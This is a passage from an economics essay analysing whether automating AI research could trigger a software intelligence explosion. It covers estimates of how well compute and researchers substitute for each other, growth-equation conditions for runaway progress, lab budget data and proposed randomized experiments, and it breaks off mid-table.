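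Labs also buy compute for their products. OpenAI writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that its revenue directly tracks its available compute, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. The panel excludes chips that serve users, because Whitfill and Wu calculated research compute from the training of released models. But labs also train larger models to sell better products, and every increase in training compute raises the panel's figure for research compute. The raw-compute regression then attributes some of this commercial growth to relative prices. The frontier-experiments version avoids most of this problem by controlling for training compute.

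Stockpiling compute for future research automation could help explain why labs spend so much more on compute than on people. It would not bias the regressions directly, though, because the panel excludes compute that has not yet produced a released model. Labs may also have had little compute to stockpile. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024 and relied on cloud companies.

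The last proposed cause, a σ that changes over time, could make the estimate too high or too low. If σ has been falling, an estimate from the whole decade is too high for today's labs, and the lower estimate from 2020 onwards would be more relevant. The commenter worried more about extrapolation, because an intelligence explosion would involve a switch from human to AI labor and far more growth than the panel covers.

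### Reverse causation and local wages

Using more compute can also cause researchers' wages to rise relative to the price of compute. Suppose an investor gives a lab enough money to triple its compute. Each researcher can now run three times as many experiments, so rival labs value them more and start making offers. The lab raises wages by 50% to keep its researchers, while the price of compute stays the same. A regression on these figures would estimate σ at ln 3/ln 1.5, or about 2.7, even though the lab didn't buy the extra compute in response to a change in prices.

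In another example from Whitfill and Wu, some third factor makes AI researchers more productive. Their wages rise because they are worth more, and they use more compute because they can do more with it.

To handle such cases, Whitfill and Wu used an instrument, a variable that changes relative prices but has no other connection with compute per worker. They chose the local wage for skilled labor, adjusted for exchange rates. A lab competes with other local employers for workers, so local pay should affect what it pays researchers. The method uses only the part of the change in relative prices that local wages predict.

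| Version | Ordinary estimate of σ | Instrumental estimate | Standard error | First-stage F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.583 | 2.768 | 0.309 | 124.9 |
| Frontier experiments | −0.103 | 0.126 | 0.384 | 9.9 |

The F-statistic for the frontier-experiments version is just under the usual threshold of 10. With the larger multiplier for four clusters, the interval for that version runs from about −1.1 to 1.3, so it does not rule out that researchers and compute are substitutes.

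Whitfill and Wu report that the results change little with the instrument, though they still list this kind of bias among the limitations of their analysis. The similarity is not very informative, because local wages, like nearly everything else in the panel, mostly rise over time. With one instrument *z*, the estimate is

$$\hat\sigma_{IV} = \frac{\text{slope of } \ln(K/L) \text{ on } \ln z}{\text{slope of } \ln(w/r) \text{ on } \ln z}$$

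If *z* grows steadily, its growth rate cancels out of the estimate, leaving the growth of compute per worker divided by the growth of compute's relative price. The ordinary regression gives the same ratio when trends dominate, so the two methods will agree whether or not there is reverse causation. An unrelated variable that also grew steadily, such as the price of coffee in San Francisco, would probably have given a similar answer.

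The high F-statistic has the same explanation. Labor became more expensive relative to compute mostly because compute got cheaper, which had little to do with what London or San Francisco employers paid. If local skilled wages rose 4% a year, the first stage would imply that each 1% rise in them raised the relative price of labor by over 13%, far too much to be their real effect on what labs pay. The F-statistic also drops once the regression controls for training compute, which has a strong upward trend too. This suggests that local wages predicted little except the trend.

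Whitfill and Wu argue that local wages affect compute per worker only through relative prices, because general pay in a city is unlikely to change a global company's research technology in a short time. That is reasonable, but wages and compute can also be linked through investment. A boom in technology investment raises skilled wages around San Francisco and also gives OpenAI and Anthropic more money for compute. Using local wages as an instrument then brings back the problem it was supposed to remove, so the assumption that wages act only through relative prices probably fails in this panel.

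Exchange rates could provide a better test. The pound fell by more than a tenth against the dollar after Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union, making DeepMind's London staff cheaper in dollars for reasons unrelated to AI. But one currency movement at one company is too little data to estimate σ, and its effect would have to be distinguished from a decade of much larger trends. Whitfill and Wu say in a footnote that they are still thinking about better instruments.

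### Experiments and surveys inside labs

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could produce the missing variation by giving teams random amounts of labor and experimental compute. This would be expensive, so they also propose using AI labor in place of people. It would be cheaper still to survey managers about how much more progress they would make with double the researchers, double the compute, or double both.

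The forum commenter's guesses are in effect answers to the first two questions. The third matters more than it might appear to. If the three answers are *a*, *b* and *c*, and λ = log₂ *c* measures the returns to doubling everything, then the CES formula implies

$$a^{\rho/\lambda} + b^{\rho/\lambda} = 1 + 2^{\rho}$$

With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1.18, an answer of 2 to the third question gives a σ of about 0.46. An answer of 1.77 gives exactly Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), and 1.7 gives a σ of about 2.25. Managers would need to know the effect of doubling their whole operation to within a few percent for their answers to settle whether the inputs are substitutes. Questions about tenfold changes might separate the cases better, though managers would have less experience with changes that large.

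### Treating all researchers as alike

Whitfill and Wu count researchers as if all were equally fast and skilled. Another forum commenter argued that extra researchers working in parallel might be complements to compute, while faster or more capable ones could substitute for it. Labs can't buy much additional speed or ability at any wage, so even with perfect price data, their past spending would not reveal whether such researchers could replace compute. Whitfill confirmed that the model treats labor as uniform and said he wanted to think more about differences in quality.

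Suppose that better researchers choose and design experiments so well that each unit of compute teaches them *z* times as much. With fixed compute and unlimited labor, the ceiling becomes

$$Y_{\max} = z\,\alpha^{1/\rho}$$

At ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, a *z* of 3 raises the ceiling from about 6 to about 17 times today's pace, which makes the bottleneck much looser without changing σ.

The AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed gave some support to this idea. They expected a compute bottleneck, but thought AI labor could get significantly more insight from limited compute through better experimental design, research directions and choice of projects. Based on the interviews, progress in the 900-fold scenario might be 2 to 20 times faster. A headcount model leaves out the part of the 900-fold increase that came from faster thinking. No one knows how large *z* could become, since some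 questions about large models may be answerable only by training one.

The quality of human researchers also affects the regression. If the average researcher becomes *h* times as productive and wages rise to match, the raw-compute equation gains the term (1 − σ) ln *h*. Steadily rising quality would pull the estimate towards 1, whether the true value is above or below it. This could make strong substitutes look weaker, but it would not make complements look like substitutes unless quality grew faster than the relative price of labor.

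Later models account for differences in AI quality but don't resolve this objection. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes AI that can do more kinds of research task from AI that produces more research per unit of compute, but leaves experimental compute for future work. Cunningham and colleagues count a smarter AI system as a larger number of ordinary ones. They also say it is unclear how people, AI systems and experiments combine, because this depends on the returns to intelligence, which researchers still understand poorly.

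## What the elasticity implies for runaway AI progress

Whether AI progress would run away depends on more than σ. Once AI systems do the research, better algorithms supply more researchers, but the remaining improvements may also get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu model both effects in one growth equation, where σ determines which of three conditions must hold for progress to run away.

### The growth equation

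Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, *K* research compute and *L* research labor. The rate at which *A* improves is

$$\dot{A} = B\,A^{\phi}\,F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

*F* is the CES formula, where α (γ in the paper) is the weight on compute, and *B* is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ represents the penalty for working in parallel. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts, so λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.8, doubling research effort makes progress only 1.74 times as fast.

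The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. Dividing the equation by *A* gives a growth rate of *B A*^(φ−1) *F*^λ. If φ is 1, a constant research effort improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find and the percentage shrinks. If φ is above 1, each advance makes the next one easier, and growth accelerates even without more researchers or chips.

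Now suppose that an AI system can replace any human AI researcher, and that running one copy takes *c* units of compute at base-year efficiency. With *H* human researchers and an amount *K*_inf of compute for running copies, labor becomes

$$L = H + \frac{A\,K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

If *A* doubles, the same chips run twice as many copies. Whitfill and Wu hold human staff and both kinds of compute fixed, so any acceleration has to come from software.

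### Three conditions for explosive growth

Growth is explosive in the paper's sense if the equation reduces to $\dot{A} = kA^{p}$ with *p* above 1, in which case *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, since some limit would prevent it. The equation could still describe a long period of accelerating progress before growth reaches that limit.

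The value of *p* depends on what happens to *F* as AI labor grows and compute stays fixed.

- If σ is below 1, *F* approaches the ceiling and stops growing. Only *A*^φ still rises, so an explosion requires φ > 1.
- If σ equals 1, *F* is *K*^α *L*^(1−α). Labor grows in proportion to *A* once human staff are a negligible part of it, so an explosion requires φ + (1 − α)λ > 1.
- If σ is above 1, the labor term eventually dwarfs the compute term and *F* grows in proportion to *A*. An explosion requires φ + λ > 1.

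Suppose φ = 0.7, λ = 0.8, labor and compute have equal weights, AI labor is already abundant, and the next doubling of efficiency takes a month. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1−*p*) times as long as the one before.

| σ | *p* | Change in doubling time | Time for ten doublings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0.7 | 23% longer each time | 30 months | Fizzles |
| 1 | 1.1 | 7% shorter each time | 7.5 months | Explodes |
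| Above 1 | 1.5 | 29% shorter each time | 3.3 months | Explodes |

If researchers and compute are substitutes, the equation reaches infinity after about three and a half months, but if they are complements, progress slows down forever with the same φ and λ.

Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI. It also fits poorly with the past decade, when algorithms improved at a roughly steady rate while research staff and compute grew quickly. If φ had been above 1, the rate of improvement should have risen even with constant inputs, and faster still with growing ones. Whitfill and Wu therefore conclude that an explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below 1.

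Forethought's own forecast rests on the middle condition, the one for σ = 1. The forum post originally said that Epoch and Forethought had both tested whether φ + λ exceeds 1, but Parker Whitfill updated it after a commenter writing for Forethought corrected this. Forethought starts from that condition but then adjusts for compute as an input to research, which leads to the σ = 1 case. The commenter thought the condition for that case more likely than not to hold.

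*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) makes the adjustment by lowering *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. In the notation used here, *r* is roughly λ/(1 − φ), and an explosion requires it to be above 1. Forethought's best guess was about 1 to 4, which it reduced to about 0.5 to 2 to account for fixed hardware. The Cobb-Douglas condition gives the same reduction when compute's weight, α, is one half, because it multiplies λ by 1 − α. The lower range extends from below 1 to above it, so the forecast of an explosion is much less secure than it would be if labor could fully replace compute.

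### If better software also makes experiments cheaper

The three conditions assume that better algorithms provide more researchers but not more experiments. On the forum, Davidson argued that they provide both. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many AI researchers on its inference chips and twice as many experiments on its research chips. The growth equation becomes

$$\dot{A} = B\,A^{\phi}\,F\!\left(AK,\; \frac{AK_{\text{inf}}}{c}\right)^{\lambda}$$

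where human labor is small enough to ignore. Doubling both inputs of the CES formula doubles its output, so *A* comes out of the brackets:

$$\dot{A} = B\,A^{\phi+\lambda}\,F\!\left(K,\; \frac{K_{\text{inf}}}{c}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The condition is now φ + λ > 1 for every value of σ. Labor and experiments grow at the same rate, so neither becomes scarce relative to the other, and it no longer matters how well one could replace the other. In the numerical example, *p* rises from 0.7 to 1.5 for complements, and the fizzle becomes an explosion. (Davidson left out the parallelization penalty, which amounts to setting λ to 1, and so gave the condition as φ > 0.)

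This is the strongest reply in the thread because an explosion still follows if compute and labor are complements, without the implausible implication that people alone could have set one off. Whitfill called it a good point and noted that it also changes the other conditions. At σ = 1, for example, compute's weight drops out, which removes one reason for halving *r*. The change also affects the estimate of σ, as discussed above for the 0.89 figure.

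#### Separate efficiencies for experiments and labor

One commenter doubted that the two inputs would improve at the same rate and expected experiments to gain less. Davidson agreed that the rates could differ and proposed two kinds of software technology, *A*_exp for the efficiency of experiments and *A*_cog for the efficiency of cognitive labor. With the parallelization penalty restored and constants left out, the equations are

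$$\dot{A}_{\text{exp}} = A_{\text{exp}}^{\phi_{\text{exp}}}\,F(A_{\text{exp}}K,\; A_{\text{cog}}K_{\text{inf}})^{\lambda}$$

$$\dot{A}_{\text{cog}} = A_{\text{cog}}^{\phi_{\text{cog}}}\,F(A_{\text{exp}}K,\; A_{\text{cog}}K_{\text{inf}})^{\lambda}$$

The same research effort drives both technologies, but ideas may run out faster in one than in the other. Parker Whitfill worked out that when σ is below 1, the slower-growing technology limits *F*.

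If cognitive labor grows more slowly than experiments, *F* grows in proportion to *A*_cog, and an explosion occurs when φ_cog + λ > 1. If experiments grow more slowly, they explode when φ_exp + λ > 1, and cognitive labor, which grows faster, must explode too. If experiments grow more slowly and do not explode, cognitive labor can explode only if φ_cog alone exceeds 1.

Davidson then simplified the result. With complements, cognitive efficiency explodes if

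$$\phi_{\text{cog}} + \lambda > 1 \;\text{ and }\; \phi_{\text{exp}} + \lambda > 1$$

or if φ_cog > 1, which is the unrealistic case where human researchers would be enough. If σ is above 1, the faster technology drives *F*, and it is enough for either sum to exceed 1.

So σ still matters when one sum is above 1 and the other is below. If λ is still 0.8 and φ_cog is still 0.7, but ideas for cheaper experiments run out quickly, with φ_exp at 0.1, the sums are 1.5 and 0.9. Progress then explodes if labor and experiments are substitutes and fizzles if they are complements. If φ_exp were 0.3 instead, both sums would be above 1 and progress would explode either way.

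Whitfill wrote that, in this framing, the distinction between complements and substitutes matters only in such mixed cases, and added, "This is an update for me." But the August version of the paper still gives the original three conditions, which make σ look more decisive than Whitfill had come to think it was.

Growth can be fast even when these conditions fail. Whitfill pointed out that growth is double-exponential when φ_cog = 1 and φ_exp + λ = 1. The compute needed per experiment then falls at a steady exponential rate, which makes the growth rate of cognitive efficiency rise exponentially. Ord argues that economists' models have neglected growth of this kind, which outpaces every exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

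### Experiments near the frontier

Davidson's argument fails in the version of the model where research depends on frontier experiments, because *A* cancels out of the ratio of research to training compute. Fixed hardware then allows only a fixed number of experiments, and with σ below 1 the condition for runaway progress goes back to φ > 1. The argument works for raw compute, but there the main estimate of σ was 2.58, so compute was not a bottleneck anyway. The estimate for frontier experiments was about zero, which makes compute a bottleneck in the version where the argument fails.

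Davidson answered that a lab can freeze the frontier, as described earlier. The number of experiments then grows with *A* again, which restores φ + λ > 1.

The intermediate case is easy to add, although neither the paper nor the thread covers it. Better algorithms raise the effective compute behind the largest model by a factor of *A*. Suppose that a useful experiment then needs *A*^θ times as much effective compute as before, where θ is between 0 and 1. Since research compute is also *A* times as effective, the number of useful experiments grows as *A*^(1−θ). Experiments grow more slowly than labor, so with σ below 1 they set the pace, and an explosion requires

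$$\phi + (1-\theta)\lambda > 1$$

If θ is 0, this is Davidson's condition, and if θ is 1, it is the original condition for complements. In the numerical example, progress explodes if θ is below about 0.63. For that to happen, the size of a useful experiment would have to grow clearly more slowly than the frontier, but labs would not need to do all their research on tiny models.

### Training efficiency and running efficiency

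Even with raw compute, the reply holds only if the same algorithmic progress makes both research compute and AI researchers more productive. Whitfill thought this assumption was reasonable but worth discussing. One commenter worried that experiments consist mostly of training models, while cognitive labor consists mostly of running them, but suggested that the two might converge if labs spent more of their experimental compute on generating data and less on testing new architectures.

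Some evidence suggests that training efficiency and runtime efficiency have improved together. Forethought reports OpenAI's measurements for image recognition, where the compute needed to run a system of a given quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, and the compute needed to train one fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Runtime efficiency therefore doubled about every 15 months and training efficiency about every 16. The two rates are harder to compare for language models. Training efficiency doubled about every eight months, and the cost of running a model of fixed quality halved about every 3.6 months from November 2021, but part of that fall in cost came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought chose a value in between and assumed that both kinds of efficiency double every six months.

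In the two-efficiency model, an explosion is possible even if one technology improves more slowly than the other. It depends on whether φ + λ is still above 1 for the slower technology. Growth rates alone are not enough to determine this, because they also depend on how much research went into each technology.

### More copies or more intelligence

Another objection in the thread was that the model uses a single number, *A*, for every kind of algorithmic progress. *A* most directly represents efficiency, so an explosion in *A* is an explosion in the number of copies a lab can run, or in their speed. The commenter who raised this found an explosion in speed and efficiency plausible, but thought an explosion in intelligence from software alone was less likely, unless it followed from running so many fast researchers. The commenter put most weight on sample efficiency, or how much a system learns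 from a given amount of data, because it affects how quickly a researcher acquires good judgment about what to try next.

Whitfill and Wu say in a footnote that explosive growth in *A* also makes intelligence explode if intelligence rises without limit as effective training compute rises. This condition is a second assumption, and the argument also requires the same *A* to apply to training and running models. Davidson also described the result as an explosion in efficiency, but thought that a lab could let the explosion run for a while and then quickly use its enormous workforce to develop superintelligence.

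Ord says models of this type describe an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labor explosion. He considers them something of a lower bound, because a lab can also work on making its AI smarter and would presumably choose the mix of efficiency and intelligence work that gave the fastest progress. This is fair if the first AI systems can already do all the research, but if they can't, adding copies may achieve much less than the equation predicts.

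Asked about AI that falls short of replacing researchers, Whitfill gave an example in which human and AI labor combine in a Cobb-Douglas formula. If AI can do a share *s* of the research tasks, the condition for substitutes becomes φ + *s*λ > 1. In the numerical example, AI would need to do only about 38% of the tasks to meet this condition. But Whitfill agreed that the Cobb-Douglas form was just an illustration, and wrote that any essential task that only humans can do will always hold back progress.

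Karthik Tadepalli makes the objection more formal in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In a model with a single stock of research labor, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible and separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency gains alone are eventually limited by the tasks AI can't do, while capability gains alone spread a fixed amount of compute over more tasks. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

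Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. The estimates suggest that a shortage of copies is more likely to prevent an explosion than a lack of ability. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so a bottleneck there would lower the probability below 49%.

### How far progress gets before the ceiling binds

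All these conditions describe what happens as *A* grows without limit. A σ just below 1 and a σ of zero both fail the original test, but the first thousandfold improvement would look very different in the two cases.

The table continues the numerical example. AI copies raise research labor 900-fold at once, as in the scenario Forethought put to AI researchers, and labor then grows in proportion to *A*. Before the jump, efficiency doubles every eight months. At that pace, a 1,000-fold gain would take 6.6 years. The calculation is illustrative and does not come from any of the sources.

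| σ | Pace just after the jump | Pace after a 1,000-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Time if experiments also get cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 3.5 times today's | 0.5 times | 5.7 years | 6 months |
| 0.83 | 6.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.1 years | 3.5 months |
| 0.91 | 9.6 times | 5.3 times | 11 months | 2.3 months |
| 1 | 15 times | 30 times | 4 months | 1.5 months |

At a σ of 0.91, progress starts slowing right after the jump, so this counts as a fizzle, but more than six years of progress still happens in 11 months. At 0.71, the value taken from manufacturing, the jump saves less than a year. If the concern is what AI companies could build in the first year after automating their research, the difference between 0.71 and 0.91 matters more than the difference between 0.91 and 1.

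The last column uses Davidson's equation, in which experiments get cheaper as fast as AI labor does. At a σ of 0.71, this cuts the time from 5.7 years to six months. That is almost as large a cut as raising σ to 1, which brings the time down to four months in the previous column. How quickly experiments get cheaper may therefore deserve as much study as σ, but lab spending data provide very little information about it.

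Forethought makes a similar point with an example in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought compares this very roughly to the current yearly progress of leading AI systems from software, better hardware and higher spending combined.

The shortest times in the table are the least reliable, because the growth equation assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately, while frontier training runs take months. Ord calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that if it stays fixed, growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large each improvement is. Labs could shorten the generation time. In an example from Forethought, a lab whose training runs take two months makes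 its algorithms 30 times more efficient. It could then cut each run to a third of its length and still train with ten times the effective compute. Some gains, such as better prompts or better software around an existing model, need no new training run. But a lab that used all its efficiency gains to train larger models would still wait two months for each one, so it could not achieve 1,000-fold gains in six or seven weeks unless most of the improvement came from elsewhere.

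## A second method: budget shares and growth rates at OpenAI

The conditions for runaway progress depend on both σ and the returns to research, λ/(1 − φ), which Forethought put at about 1 to 4 before adjusting for fixed hardware. In their 2025 article for Epoch's newsletter, Ho and Whitfill estimated these returns from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. They used OpenAI's budget to work out how much compute contributes to research at the current mix of inputs, and did not try to estimate σ.

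### Why a budget share equals an elasticity

Suppose a lab spends $67 of every $100 on compute and $33 on people. Adding 1% more compute costs 67 cents, and 1% more people costs 33 cents. If the lab has chosen the cheapest mix, an extra dollar buys the same amount of research whether it goes to compute or people, so 1% more compute must add about twice as much research as 1% more people. With constant returns to scale, 1% more of both adds 1% more research, so compute contributes 0.67% and people contribute 0.33%, matching their budget shares.

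Cunningham and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs. Let *R* be research effort and let *X_i* be the amount of input *i*, which costs *p_i* per unit. A cost-minimizing lab sets each price equal to μ ∂*R*/∂*X_i*, where μ is the cost of one more unit of research effort. Under constant returns to scale, Euler's theorem makes the lab's total spending equal to μ*R*, so the budget share is

$$S_i = \frac{p_iX_i}{\mu R} = \frac{X_i}{R}\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial X_i}$$

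The last expression is the elasticity of research effort with respect to input *i*. Assuming constant returns is harmless here, because the exponent λ captures any departure from them. Assuming that labs minimize costs is riskier, given the gap between Anthropic's spending and one commenter's guesses about its output.

### From growth rates to returns

If efficiency grows at a constant rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find. The growth equation then gives

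$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} = \frac{g_A}{\varepsilon_K g_K + (1-\varepsilon_K)g_L}$$

where *g_A*, *g_K* and *g_L* are the growth rates of efficiency, compute and staff, and ε_K is compute's budget share. Ho and Whitfill used these values:

| Input | Continuous yearly rate | Yearly multiple | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.3 | 3.7 | OpenAI's yearly compute spending |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3 | OpenAI's staff counts |
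| Efficiency | 1.1 | 3.0 | Estimates for training language models |

With a compute share of 0.67, research effort grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year. The returns are 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

That figure describes a period when compute and staff were both growing. If hardware is fixed, only labor grows, and in the Cobb-Douglas case its elasticity stays at one third. The returns then fall to about 0.32, well below the threshold of 1, so each doubling of efficiency adds much less research effort than the next doubling requires.

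The compute share is the midpoint of two estimates. OpenAI's reported $700 million in salaries and $1 billion in research compute give 0.59. Ho and Whitfill got about 0.75 by counting only research staff, adding equity and using a broader measure of research and development.

| Compute share | Returns when both inputs grow | Returns with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
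| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

The share barely affects the first result, because compute and staff grew at fairly similar rates. It strongly affects the second result, because it determines how much research responds to labor alone.

The figure for compute growth looks too low. The formula needs growth in the amount of compute, but Ho and Whitfill describe their figure as coming from spending, and a dollar bought more compute each year. Adding the improvement in chip price-performance that Cottier and colleagues used, about 0.32 a year, raises compute growth to 1.62 and lowers the two results to 0.81 and 0.27. OpenAI's more recent spending growth is slower, at about threefold a year according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a listing from November 2026. That would put the results at 1.08 and 0.36 before any correction for prices. The first result is therefore too close to 1 to tell whether it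 is above or below, but the second stays well below 1.

The second result would reach 1 at the central share only if efficiency grew about 31-fold a year. Even the estimate of tenfold growth for the whole process of building a model gives 0.67.

In the Cobb-Douglas case, this conclusion holds even if better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, as Davidson argues. If experiments needed less compute during an explosion, they were presumably also needing less from 2022 to 2025, and the growth of research effort in those years should include this. Including it lowers the estimated returns to 0.58. The whole 0.58 applies on fixed hardware, since better algorithms increase both experiments and AI labor, but it is still below 1. In this version too, efficiency would need to grow about 31-fold a year to reach the threshold.

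### Estimates from published papers

Ho and Whitfill also estimated the returns in a more traditional way, measuring research effort by the number of papers published in a field, as counted in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists their results as 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). Their central estimate for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards, was also above 1.

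These numbers are much more favorable to an explosion than 0.96, but they don't account for the compute bottleneck. Multiplying them by one third to adjust for it gives 0.63 for language models and 0.42 for computer vision. Ho and Whitfill write that this adjustment puts all their estimates below 1. That is true of the central estimates, but the top of the range for language models would still be 1.07.

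The paper counts give higher returns because they imply slower growth in research effort. With efficiency growing at 1.1 a year, returns of 1.89 correspond to effort growing about 1.8-fold a year, while the OpenAI figures imply 3.2-fold. Neither measure is very good. A count of language papers misses work in other fields, such as the computer vision research behind the residual connections in the transformer. OpenAI's staff and compute figures exclude academic research. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs probably grew more slowly, so including them would raise the estimated returns. As a counterargument, they say outside ideas may be much less useful to a lab if nobody knows whether they work at the scale of its largest models.

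They are also unsure that efficiency grew at a constant rate, and suggest that reasoning models may have sped up that growth. If so, the ratio of growth rates (*g_A* divided by the growth of effort) understates the returns, λ/(1 − φ), because efficiency growth can accelerate only if research effort grows faster than the rate needed to offset ideas getting harder to find.

The rate of efficiency growth is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a similar ratio, but with only staff growth in the denominator, and draws on estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The lowest estimate includes only improvements that help equally at every scale. In the paper's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

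### What one budget share leaves open

OpenAI's budget can tell us the elasticity of research effort with respect to labor only at today's mix. The figure of 0.32 also requires that elasticity to stay the same as labor multiplies, which is true only if σ is 1. In a CES function where compute's share today is *s*, multiplying labor by *N* on fixed compute changes labor's elasticity to

$$\varepsilon_L(N) = \frac{(1-s)N^{\rho}}{s+(1-s)N^{\rho}}$$

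The table applies this formula to the 900-fold increase from Forethought's interviews. All three rows start from the same budget.

| σ | Labor's elasticity today | After a 900-fold increase in labor | Returns with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 2.58 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge in their appendix that if both inputs are essential, as in the first row, fixed compute rules out an explosion whatever the returns. In the last row, labor has almost entirely replaced compute, and the returns still fall just short of 1. I wouldn't read much into the shortfall, since small changes in any of the growth rates would remove it. The range from 0.03 to 0.93 matters more, because it shows how much the method leaves out by setting σ aside.

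Budget shares from several years could help, but comparing them with prices would repeat Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute regression, including its problem with shared trends.

### The 2026 calibration

Whitfill and Wu returned to the subject with Cunningham and six other economists in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, first released in July 2026 and revised in September. The paper calls their 2025 estimates of σ inconclusive and does not use them in its calibration. It asks how much more research effort a lab gets when its AI becomes more capable, whatever the reason. In their model, progress accelerates on fixed inputs if

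$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the returns to research, where *g_R* is the growth rate of research effort. The second is how much research effort responds to AI capabilities, and the third is how much capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency.

They set the first term to 1 because they assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. This is close to Ho and Whitfill's 0.96. For the third term, they measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch calculates from many benchmarks. A regression of the index on the logarithm of training compute has a slope of about 6.5, so tripling efficiency should add about seven points. Those seven points would triple research effort only if each point increased it by about 15%.

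They compare this threshold with a rough estimate from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the feedback falls short of the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from a survey that Anthropic published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the two halves of the calculation do not quite match. It also measures the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. If labor's elasticity is one third, a fourfold gain in labor raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. But an average over the period could hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues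 expect the effect per point to be increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

In a note on the paper, METR (2026), the AI evaluation organization where Whitfill and Cunningham work, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The note also says that an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

### When some of the labor is AI

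Ho and Whitfill could measure labor by counting staff because AI agents did little of OpenAI's research in most of the years they studied. Counting staff is no longer enough. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI services a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days, which is roughly the base salary Cottier and colleagues estimated for an AI researcher.

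An hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time, but agents now do too much of the work to leave out. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide research spending into people, experimental compute, and inference compute for running AI researchers. Growth in research effort becomes

$$g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K$$

where *S* is each input's share of spending, *E* is experimental compute and *K* is now inference compute alone. They found no data on the third share. But they quote OpenAI's report from July that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If spending on agents grew at that pace for a year, even a 5% share would add about 0.46 to the growth of research effort. Ho and Whitfill's returns would fall from 0.96 to about 0.71, unless efficiency had also started to grow faster.

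Agents cause a second problem because they run on compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking compute's share of research spending as a sign of automation, since the share should rise as AI systems take over work from people. In Ho and Whitfill's formula, a higher compute share means labor matters less. If agents pushed the share from 0.67 to 0.8, the estimated returns on fixed compute would fall from 0.32 to 0.18, and an explosion would seem less likely even as AI took over more of the research. To avoid this, a lab would have to report spending on agents separately from spending on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask for this breakdown, and for total research spending together with a price index that reflects how quickly compute gets cheaper.

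### What a two-by-two experiment would show

Ho and Whitfill mainly recommended running experiments, for example by giving researchers random compute budgets and seeing how much each one discovers. The budgets have to be random because successful projects attract resources. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher than other runs of the same agent and model, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. The extra compute may have helped, but agents may also have kept going because their search was already going well. A lab that gives more chips to its most promising teams produces the same kind of correlation.

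Cunningham and colleagues want labs to randomize labor as well as compute. Suppose a lab randomly assigns similar teams to four groups, and each team spends three months reducing the compute needed to train a certain model. The table gives invented figures for each group's average progress relative to the first group.

| | Normal compute | Double compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normal staff | 1.0 | 1.4 |
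| Double staff | 1.2 | ? |

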